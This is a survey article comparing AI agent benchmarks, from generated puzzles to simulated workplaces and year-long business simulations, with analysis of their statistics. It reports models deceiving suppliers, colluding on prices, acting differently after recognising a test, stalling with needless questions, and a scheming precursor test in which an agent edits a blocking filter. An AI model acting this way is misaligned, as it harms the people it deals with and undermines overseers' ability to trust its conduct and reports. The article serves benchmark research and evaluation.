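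To test the length control, the team removed all decoys and ran three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on grids with 1 to 21 hidden slots (H). The number of steps rose roughly in proportion to H. To test the difficulty control, they fixed H at 15 and raised the number of decoys (B) from 0 to 25. All three models scored lower as B grew.

Both controls work, but they are not fully separate. Raising H makes a task harder as well as longer, because each extra slot is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that fills each slot correctly 98% of the time would complete only 65% of grids with 21 hidden slots. H is a better measure of task length than step count, which becomes unreliable once models start failing. The smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged 283.5 steps per task and scored 0.6%, while the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 175.4 steps and scored 74.7%.

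The main experiment tested 13 open models, and the largest Qwen3.5 model did best with 84.9%. It used 324 puzzles, one for each combination of six values of H, nine values of B and six subject areas. The result for each pair of H and B values is therefore based on six puzzles, which is surprisingly few given that the benchmark can generate any number.

### Agentick's 37 tasks

AgentCE-Bench varies one puzzle, whereas Agentick has 37 generated tasks on small grids, in six categories: navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation and multi-agent coordination. In one task, the agent must collect coloured keys in the right order to get through a chain of locked doors. Each task has four difficulty levels, which set things such as the grid size, the number of keys and the number of moves allowed.

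Its main contribution is a common interface that can present the same state as a map made of text characters, a description in prose, a structured list, an image or an array of numbers. A language model can receive the map, a reinforcement-learning agent can receive the image, and a person can play the same episode. Scores run from 0, the result of random moves, to 1, the result of a reference program the builders wrote for the task.

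| Agent | Practice on Agentick | Overall score | Success on easy tasks | Success on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 example moves | 0.447 | 64.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 0.309 | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 2 million steps per task and level | 0.287 | 60.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 0.228 | 44.5% | 9.8% |

All four agents succeeded less often at each step from easy to expert, which is good evidence that the levels track difficulty. The overall scores are harder to compare because PPO was trained separately for each of the 148 combinations of task and level, while GPT-5 mini was not trained on any of them. The ranking also changes by category, with the fine-tuned model leading in four, GPT-5 mini in generalisation and PPO in multi-agent coordination.

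Berseth also ran three commercial models on the hard level and found five reasoning tasks that none of them ever solved, including graph colouring and a puzzle about switching off lights. Berseth suggests that prompting alone can't produce systematic search, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the models were the cheaper versions in their families and the harness showed them only the current board, with no record of their earlier moves. Even asking for brief reasoning before each move raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 0.023 to 0.228.

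### When a language model writes the environments

A template can vary only what its builder thought to make variable. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by having a language model write the whole environment. It is designed for testing assistants like OpenClaw, which users connect to their email, calendars and other services.

A user might ask for ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty. The *parser* breaks the request into actions the agent must take, objects that must exist and constraints the agent must respect. The *generator* then writes the instructions, chooses the tools, fills simulated services with data and sets the scoring rules. If the request involves a service that ClawEnvKit doesn't have, the generator writes a mock version and asks the user to confirm it.

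The *validator* first checks the format, including whether the scoring weights add up to one and whether any safety rule forbids an action the task requires. It then checks that everything the parser listed appears in the task. Finally, a language model checks for impossible demands, such as fetching tomorrow's emails. If an environment fails, the system retries up to three times before discarding it.

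Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments this way in 18 hours, for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. They estimate that people took 208 hours to write the 104 tasks in the Claw-Eval suite.

This flexibility makes the answer less certain. AgentCE-Bench creates a solution before it creates the puzzle, whereas ClawEnvKit relies on a model's judgment that a task is feasible. A language model may also decide up to 55% of the score. Li and colleagues set this cap to keep most of every score deterministic, but it still allows the model to decide more than half.

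Their evidence that the generated tasks are as good as human-written ones is also limited. A language model rated the generated tasks higher for coherence (0.59 against 0.51) and slightly higher for clarity. Li and colleagues attribute the coherence gap to presentation, because Claw-Eval keeps its scoring rules in code that the model couldn't inspect.

### Learning the template

New seeds prevent an agent from memorising answers, but it can still learn the template. Agentick shows how much this can raise a score. Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples, each pairing a map with a reference program's move and no explanation. The model's score without a reasoning prompt rose from 0.023 to 0.447, well above GPT-5 mini's.

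On the generalisation tasks, which involve inferring a rule from a few demonstrations or coping with a shifting maze, the fine-tuned model still trailed GPT-5 mini by 0.350 to 0.437. Judged by overall scores alone, the small model would look like the more capable agent. Berseth tested it on the same 37 tasks it had trained for, so the experiment doesn't show how much of what it learned would carry over to a game outside the set.

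Tasks on different subjects can share the same structure. AgentCE-Bench covers courses, groceries, travel, staff rotas, meals and computer parts, but all six domains use the same grid and the same two kinds of wrong candidate. The 27-billion-parameter model scored between 68.5% and 79.6% across them. Yang and colleagues present the similar scores as a sign of consistency, but one would expect similar scores from a single puzzle with six sets of labels.

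ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, takes the opposite approach. Its games share a software engine, but the designers require each one to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they check this by comparing the programs needed to solve the games. If two games each take a 100-line program to solve separately, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. AgentCE-Bench's six subjects would almost certainly be too similar by this test.

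Each game has at least six levels, and later levels introduce new mechanisms or recombine old ones, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026). The designers limit the games to basic ideas about objects and space, and calibrate difficulty by having people play them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the scoring metric compares the agent's number of actions on each level with that of people seeing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

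The best verified score was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. By November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Much of the rise depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the latest scores with the standard harness as 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

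Making every game different therefore kept the benchmark hard for about half a year. It's unclear how much of the progress came from a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules and how much from practice on similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned that the reasoning of leading models depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, which creates new forms of contamination. A model can benefit from training on many similar puzzles even if it has never seen one from the test.

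Some evidence suggests that agents learn during the game. A system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model and no training on the test games. It tried short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. GPT-6 Astra also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

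Now that agents have reached 100%, ARC Prize needs new games, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. By contrast, the builders of a generator can raise H or B within an afternoon. But if agents have already learned the template, a bigger grid may only measure how carefully they apply it.

### Agreement with realistic suites

People who use generated tasks to choose an agent for real work need to know whether the agent that does best on them also does best on the job. The direct test is to run the same agents on a generated suite and a realistic one and compute the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

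The evidence from these benchmarks is mostly weaker than that. Yang and colleagues show that larger Qwen3.5 models beat smaller ones, but almost any test of reasoning would produce that order. For ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues matched a smaller generated suite to Claw-Eval's 104 tasks by the services they use. They could have compared how the two suites rank agents, but they compared the quality of the tasks instead.

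Li and colleagues report that every model's scores on the small generated suite and the full one differ by less than 2%, but their own table shows MiniMax M2.5 at 43.6% on the full suite and 51.4% on the small one. That model moves from last of eight to fifth, while the top four keep their places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.86. Since two samples from the same generator don't fully agree, we shouldn't expect perfect agreement between the small suite and a realistic one.

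The ranking also looks odd. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, beats Claude Opus 4.6 on both suites, although METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The two models completed almost the same share of the work on the full suite, but Opus 4.6 broke a safety rule more often, and any violation reduces a task's score to zero. An employer might reasonably prefer the model that follows the rules, but the ranking is weak evidence of which model could handle a harder job.

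Two models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 can be compared with their scores on real work, though people designed its games to be distinct instead of drawing them from a template. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks put them in the same order, with averages of 82% and 65%. In ARC Prize's main table, however, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%. Two models are far too few to establish a correlation, and their order on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness.

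## The case for simulated workplaces and businesses that keep running

An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't change until the agent moves, and a wrong answer on one AgentCE-Bench grid doesn't affect the next. In a month of running the bicycle shop, however, the agent would have to notice for itself that brake pads were low. While it waited for a delivery, one customer would want a refund and another would move an appointment. If the pads never came, the shop would turn away repairs in the second week and might not have enough money to restock in the fourth. Grading the state of the shop at the end of the month takes all of this into account, while a benchmark that gives the agent each job separately, with a fresh database, misses most of it.

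Some evidence suggests that agents' results on separate tasks are a poor guide to how they handle the work as a whole. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that, in a test of three agent systems, completion rates fell from 16.7% with 12 concurrent tasks to 8.7% with 46. If those are shares of the assigned tasks, the agents finished about two tasks under the lighter load and four under the heavier one, which left about 42 unfinished. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, put coding agents in simulated engineering organisations where 26 colleagues each knew part of what to build. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

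*MiniCorp* (2026) observes that designers of these tests have to choose between detail and duration. EnterpriseArena runs for 132 simulated months, but inside an abstract financial model. Benchmarks with realistic mailboxes, files and colleagues usually cover a day or less.

### Clocks, events and colleagues

A simulated workplace needs persistent state, meaning databases, mailboxes and bank balances that keep the agent's changes. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early simulated software firm, already used language models to play the agent's colleagues. But each of its tasks creates or resets its own environment, as Hua and Lian (2026) point out in *WorkWorlds*, so a mistake in one task can't cause problems in another.

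A simulated workplace also needs a clock. In YC-Bench, the agent moves time forward with a command that jumps to the next event, such as payday, so it can think for any length of time without the clock advancing. In *Gaia2* (2026), by Froger, Andrews and colleagues, the clock keeps running while the model thinks, so a meeting may move while an agent spends four minutes reasoning.

Events can happen at a fixed time or in response to something else. In the bicycle shop, the first supplier might run out of pads at 11 p.m. on Monday whatever the agent does, while the second might confirm an order two minutes after the agent places it. Gaia2 stores the dependencies between events as a graph. A separate setting controls which events trigger a notification and which ones the agent has to find by looking.

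Either a script or a language model supplies what the simulated colleagues and customers say. A script gives the same reply in every run but can't handle unforeseen questions. A language model can handle them, but it may reveal information it should withhold for the task.

Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. People wrote 800 of them, and the rest are variations that add random faults or replace the apps with other agents. In one scenario, the agent must message the colleagues its user is meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The best model in the original tests, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, succeeded in 42% of scenarios but failed on the time-sensitive ones. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show that long reasoning can make an agent miss deadlines. A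 benchmark can't measure this if its clock stops while the model reasons.

A running clock also makes the score depend on the speed of the provider's servers. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead counts every turn as 30 simulated seconds for all models, so that a missed deadline reflects poor judgment rather than slow hardware. This allows a cleaner comparison of models, though Gaia2's clock is closer to what a waiting customer would experience.

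Gaia2 grades a run by comparing each of the agent's state-changing actions with a reference list. The agent must make all the required changes with the right details, in an order that respects their dependencies, and within the time allowed. It can read as much as it likes without penalty. On 450 human-labelled runs, this method agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

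### Workdays in which nobody assigns the tasks

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) is the most complete test of an ordinary workday. It has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues, and the agent works a nine-hour day in each. The agent handles routine duties while advancing a project whose subtasks only colleagues in other departments can complete, and new events arrive throughout the day. It also has to follow a company handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Programs check the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited.

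A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every duty and takes no prohibited action. Of 18 models, Claude Fable 5.2 solved the most days, 69.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 55.4%, and 13 models solved fewer than 20%. With 56 days, the top score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the exact lead is uncertain, but the gap between the leaders and the other 13 is far too large to be chance. The top score is strong for a test this strict, but even the best agent gets something wrong on three days in ten, so an employer could not leave it unsupervised.

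*AutoBuddy-Bench* looks more closely at one part of this, whether an agent can find its own work. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) generate six months of a company's history and derive 120 tasks from its events. In one example, three AI training runs finish, and a lab rule lets researchers compare only runs trained on the same data. The run with the best result used more data than the others, so an engineer who has read the rule should recommend a different run. The agent sees an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files on a given day, lists the tasks the employee seems to owe, and carries out those that match real ones. The grader compares the workspace before and after.

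Scoring the two stages separately shows where each of the 17 models loses marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 never found about 60 of the 120 tasks and scored 0.23 overall. Claude Opus 5.5, which came first with 0.70, missed about six and lost most of its marks carrying out the work. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh because it stopped to ask a question or reported itself blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted.

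In a real office somebody might have answered those questions within a minute, but here a model that stops to ask usually loses most or all of the marks. Many of the questions do seem to have been unnecessary, since Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts at three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol stopped every time. The scoring is too lenient in another respect. Grok 4.7 listed about 68 requests per run that somebody had already dealt with. Reopening them would annoy colleagues in a real office, but Grok still came fourth because the harness only carries out tasks that match real ones.

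Much work consists of waiting, which most benchmarks leave out. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 monitoring tasks on replicas of ten popular web applications. In one, the agent must watch a jobs page, apply if a new post mentions a particular skill, and tell the user. The environment replays a fixed sequence of events over ten minutes, or longer if the tester chooses. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without those tasks, an agent could do well by always announcing the event just before time ran out.

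SentinelBench also records how quickly the agent reacts and how much it spends. An agent that checks a page every 30 seconds for 40 minutes makes 80 checks and notices the event after 15 seconds on average. If it checks every five minutes, it makes only eight checks, but the average delay rises to two and a half minutes. A better tool can avoid much of this trade-off. Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 either a timer that woke it at intervals or a tool that watched the page and woke it when the condition seemed to hold. On 40-minute tasks, the agent completed 56% at a cost of $4.65 with the timer, and 69% at a cost of $0.48 with the watching tool.

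OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on hour-long computer tasks, a weak area in METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons across fields. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports that an agent called Sai reached 73% in August, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Cross infers that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such operational tasks without human help. That holds for the benchmark's tasks, but a company's tasks may be quite different.

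### A year in business

Business simulations cover much longer periods in less detail. In Vending-Bench, introduced in 2025 by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models ran a simulated vending machine. They fell into loops from which they rarely recovered, and some invented facts or made legal threats. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* starts the agent with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version added disruptions such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

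Current models no longer collapse in the same way. GPT-6 Astra leads the September results with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The differences now depend more on how well the agents buy and bargain.

In Vending-Bench, as He and colleagues note, a wrong price shows up in the next day's sales, whereas an agent running a startup in YC-Bench may not discover for months that it chose the wrong clients. The agent has eight employees whom it can't replace. It accepts contracts, assigns staff to them and advances the clock. Each successful contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it and builds the client's trust, which can cut the work on later contracts by up to half. If the firm misses a deadline, it pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee and loses some of its reputation.

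About a third of the clients are adversarial. They pay well, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount. The agent can identify these clients only from the record of failures. Because the harness keeps only the last 20 turns of conversation, the agent has to write down which clients to avoid in a notes file that it sees on every turn.

Over three seeds each, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million on average. Two of the other models made smaller profits, and seven ended below the $200,000 they had started with. Two-thirds of the runs had no blacklist in their notes, and adversarial clients caused 47% of bankruptcies. The researchers looked closely at four models:

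| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | Kept a blacklist, but accepted a contract from a client on it in August |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | Repeated the same four commands every turn and failed 12 adversarial contracts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | Resolved to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn |
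| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | Noted bad clients and dwindling cash, but seldom acted on its notes |

Sonnet's mistake was damaging because an employee on four contracts works at a quarter of the speed on each, while all four deadlines approach at the normal rate. Sonnet averaged about seven contracts at once, while the three leading models averaged 1.5 to 2.5. But in their instructions, He and colleagues advised every agent to run several contracts at a time and to start a second one before advancing the clock. Sonnet took this much too far, but some of what the researchers count as poor planning may have come from following bad advice.

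The successful firms pulled ahead within about 60 simulated days, which fits the idea that early choices compound. But a model that chooses clients well in January probably also chooses well in June, so the widening gap doesn't prove that the early choices caused it. Giving a weak model the accounts and client relationships that a strong one had built by March would help separate the two explanations.

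### Drifting goals and learning from experience

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal over a long run. A final bank balance is poor evidence of drift, because an agent can pursue profit all year and still be bad at business. The notes in YC-Bench are better evidence, because a researcher can compare what an agent decided with what it did. Sonnet broke its rule one turn after writing it, too soon for drift to explain it. Opus 4.6's lapse in August looks more like drift, but it is a single lapse in an otherwise profitable run.

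YC-Bench also keeps the instruction to maximise funds and avoid bankruptcy visible on every turn, so it is hard for an agent to forget its goal, though it can still forget its strategy. To measure goal drift properly, a benchmark would have to put the agent in the same situation early and late in a run and compare its choices. This is difficult because the business grows and later contracts are harder.

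Giving the agent a longer memory doesn't reliably help. When He and colleagues kept 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of conversation for four of the models, three did best with 30 and the other with 20.

Long operation could also make an agent better, as it does a new employee. The largest study of this is ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026), which covers 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and office work. Agents worked on each for at least 12 hours. They could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned a score or comments, as often as a short waiting period allowed. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a curve that the researchers call log-sigmoid:

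$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A hypothetical agent with $S_{\max} = 60$, $t_{\text{mid}} = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$ would score 30 after two hours, 45 after six and 54 after 18. Its score keeps rising, but the second tripling of the time adds less than the first.

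The researchers derive the curve from a simple model of discovery. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached. What it has already worked out helps it to find more, so progress is proportional to $x$, but progress also slows as less remains to be found, so it is proportional to $1-x$ as well. They further assume that harder discoveries take multiplicatively more searching, which makes the logarithm of time the natural scale. This gives

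$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x),$$

whose solution is the curve above.

The log-sigmoid fits very closely over 12 hours, with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. The $R^2$ stayed above 0.99 when the team extended some runs to 72 hours, though the longer runs covered only 18 tasks and two models. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves also fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The study is therefore good evidence that average progress is S-shaped in log time, but weak evidence for this particular formula. The forecasts are more persuasive, because curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within a point on average.

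An agent that keeps trying will sometimes get lucky, so a rising best score doesn't by itself show learning. ByteDance Seed therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six fresh two-hour runs. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best restart 36.1, so the agent benefited from its experience. A longer context window also raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.4 points after 12 hours. He and colleagues found the opposite with longer histories, though they tested different models on a very different task.

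Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, a model from April 2026 improved about eight times as much over two hours as one from September 2025. The researchers estimate that this improvement doubles roughly every three months, which is close to METR's latest doubling time for time horizons.

An agent can learn by trial and error more freely in EdgeBench than in a business, because bad submissions carry no penalty. In one task, reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, the agent submitted 224 times and noticeably improved its best score 27 times. A shop manager couldn't afford to place 197 unhelpful orders while looking for 27 good ones.

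*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether experience carries over from one assignment to the next. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same job, and the agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7% of assignments and completed 23.3% of tasks. The authors take this as a sign that agents struggle to keep learning, but an agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete about 24% of tasks. The results are roughly what one would expect if experience made no difference, or if it helped just enough to offset rising difficulty. Running the later assignments with and without the earlier ones would show whether experience helps.

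### What the simulator adds to the score

Results from long simulations can vary a lot by chance. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 ± $1,181, so their order means little. YC-Bench runs each model on three seeds, which is too few to rank models with similar results. More seeds would have been affordable, since running all 12 models once cost about $154 in model fees and twenty seeds each would have cost about $3,100.

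Simulated people are another source of noise. Barres and colleagues cite studies in which changing only the simulator affected agents' scores, and they discard any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written. They also report that ORGWorld gives its simulated coworkers prewritten lines, which keeps runs comparable but makes the coworkers less realistic.

An agent may also realise that it is in a simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. The same model came first on ORGWorld. Its suspicion may explain its timid trading, but nobody has shown this by testing the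 model on a version it doesn't recognise. If recognition does change how agents trade, a famous simulation will become less informative as more models encounter descriptions of it.

Profit is a crude measure even when the agent takes the business seriously. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that models running rival machines in an earlier contest began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Scoring agents by their bank balance counts money gained in these ways as success. ORGWorld's check for prohibited actions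 is better, at least for misconduct that its designers thought to prohibit.

The builder's choices are the hardest problem to remove, and Hua and Lian measured their effect directly. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records and had two industry experts write eight tasks based on events there. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as the builders of most benchmarks do. The median selection had nine items, although some of the employees involved could see 775 files.

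Three agents then did the tasks in 192 runs, half with files selected by an expert and half with every file the employee could see. They met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. The share of criteria for which they read the necessary evidence fell from 90.4% to 72.8%. When they found the evidence, they performed about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files mainly made the evidence harder to find. This supports building the company first and the tasks afterwards, because an agent given only the relevant documents doesn't have to search for them.

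Swapping one expert's selection of files for the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. The choice of files also affected some agents more than others. Grok 4.6 trailed Claude Opus 5 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with the selected ones, though the ranking of the agents stayed the same. These figures are rough because they come from eight tasks from a single company, and the true drop from 76.7% could plausibly be between 1 and 16 points.

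Hua and Lian recommend that benchmark builders report how they chose the materials and, where possible, rerun the test in an environment somebody else built. A benchmark with many companies, such as ORGWorld, can average out the peculiarities of each company, but not the habits its builders brought to all 56.

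## The case for testing one ability at a time

If an agent runs the bicycle shop for a month and ends with no brake pads and no money, the final accounts don't show why. It may have planned its purchases badly, missed the cancelled order, or never found out how to order from the second supplier. A diagnostic benchmark tests these abilities separately. One test gives the agent the stock figures and asks for a purchasing plan. A second starts on Tuesday morning, with a cancelled order in the database, and checks whether the agent notices. A third asks it to order from a supplier whose system it hasn't used before. If the agent fails only the second test, its developers know to work on how it notices changes.

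Such tests are also far cheaper than long tasks. Across 17 models, runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of hard terminal tasks, took 88.9 minutes and cost $10.80 on average. The mean pass rate was 6.4%, so each success cost about $170. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild one bioinformatics program without seeing the original code.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.007 per question on PlanBench, a set of short planning problems, and $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified. At those prices, all 4,000 PlanBench questions cost $28 and measure the success rate with a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $595, for a standard error of up to 2.2 points. A developer can repeat the $28 test after every change to the model. Two runs of a short test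 are also easier to compare, because both start from a state the tester chose and end before small differences can compound.

### Abilities upstream of autonomy

Short tests would be even more useful if they predicted how agents do on long tasks. In 2025, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are *precursors*, meaning abilities that autonomous work on long tasks depends on. In the bicycle shop, an agent might show persistence by checking the order every day, dexterity by filling in the order form correctly, and adaptability by switching to the other supplier.

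The researchers wrote simple, procedurally generated tests, called *proxies*, for these abilities. They compared agents' scores on the proxies with their scores on other tests, including SWE-bench, and used the proxies to predict the SWE-bench scores. An adaptability proxy based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at *r* = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and three other proxies correlated above 0.8. One proxy that takes only about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds. The actual SWE-bench scores fell within the predictions' error bars, but the error bars were so large that a prediction could have been far off and still counted as correct.

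These results are promising but preliminary, as Brown and colleagues say. The highest of several correlations is likely to be partly due to chance. A correlation also doesn't establish that adaptability contributes to other abilities, because stronger models tend to do better on almost every test, so a vocabulary quiz might also have predicted SWE-bench scores fairly well.

*APTBench* (2025) offers some evidence against that explanation. It tests skills that agents need, such as planning and choosing actions, in models that have been through only the first stage of training. Its scores correlate much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than general benchmark scores do. This holds for its research tasks as well as its software tasks, so shared subject matter can't be the whole reason.

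*AutoLab* (2026), which has agents work on research and engineering problems for hours, supports the emphasis on persistence. The main predictor of success was whether an agent kept testing and revising its work. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin, while most of the other leading models stopped early or used up their budgets without submitting anything. But *AutoLab* measured persistence during the long task itself, where an agent may keep going because its work is going well. Testing persistence separately would avoid this problem.

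Precursor tests have also clearly failed as predictors in one case. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reviews tests the company built as early warnings of scheming, where an AI covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes. The tests covered reasoning about oneself and about what other people know. In one, the agent must write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is blocking the word, and change the filter.

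Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on each of these tests and on its later tests of scheming itself. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting the scheming results, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. The hard tests tended to depend on one unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. Precursor scores correlated with general capability (*r* = 0.816). Apollo Research recommends testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible. Precursors may not fail as badly for long tasks, since a scheming test also depends on what a model is inclined to do. Even so, these results are a good reason to check any proposed precursor against the long task before relying on it.

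Even an accurate predictor can be useless for diagnosis. Song and colleagues selected 100 items from 19 inexpensive benchmarks to predict scores on each of four agent benchmarks. They left out one of 14 models at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly. Sampling the agent benchmark itself would cost about 100 times as much for the same accuracy.

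In the proxy for SWE-benchVerified, however, 65 of the 100 items test visual understanding, although the benchmark's task is to fix code from a written description. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models could already handle the coding and planning items, so the visual ones separated the models better. Training a model on visual puzzles probably wouldn't help it fix more bugs. The proxy also depends on new models resembling the 14 used to build it.

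### What only a joint test can show

In a joint test, the agent has to use several abilities in one task. Suppose an agent passes 90% of planning tests, 80% of adaptation tests and 70% of tool-discovery tests, and a joint task requires each ability once. If success at each is independent of success at the others, the agent should complete

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4\%$$

of the joint tasks. The observed rate could differ a good deal from this even if each ability works exactly as often as it did alone. The individual failure rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, so if no two failures ever fall on the same task, the agent fails 60% of tasks and completes 40%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it completes 70%, the rate of its weakest ability.

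A joint rate below 40% therefore means at least one ability works less well in the joint task than alone. One reason could be that separate tests tell the agent what to do. An agent that looks for a tool when asked may not look for one unprompted while handling an order. An early step can also succeed by its own standard but cause problems later. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bottle with a grip that is fine for fetching it but wrong for pouring.

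Everitt and colleagues found a drop of this kind in their block-tower experiment. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The longer transcript didn't account for the drop. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a chosen arrangement equally well whether building was the whole task or the end of a larger one. The models are old, so the experiment is better evidence that such drops can happen than that current agents have them.

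A joint rate above 70% means either that the agent does better in context or that the task doesn't need all three abilities. For example, an agent that checks its orders carefully might recover from a poor plan.

Joint rates between 40% and 70% are harder to interpret, because variation in task difficulty can raise the joint rate on its own. For example, an agent might never fail on the easy half of the tasks but have success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% for the three abilities on the hard half. Its averages would still be 90%, 80% and 70%. It would succeed at all three on 19.2% of the hard tasks, so its overall joint rate would be 59.6%. That is about 9 points above the 50.4% found by multiplying the averages, even though the abilities are independent within every task.

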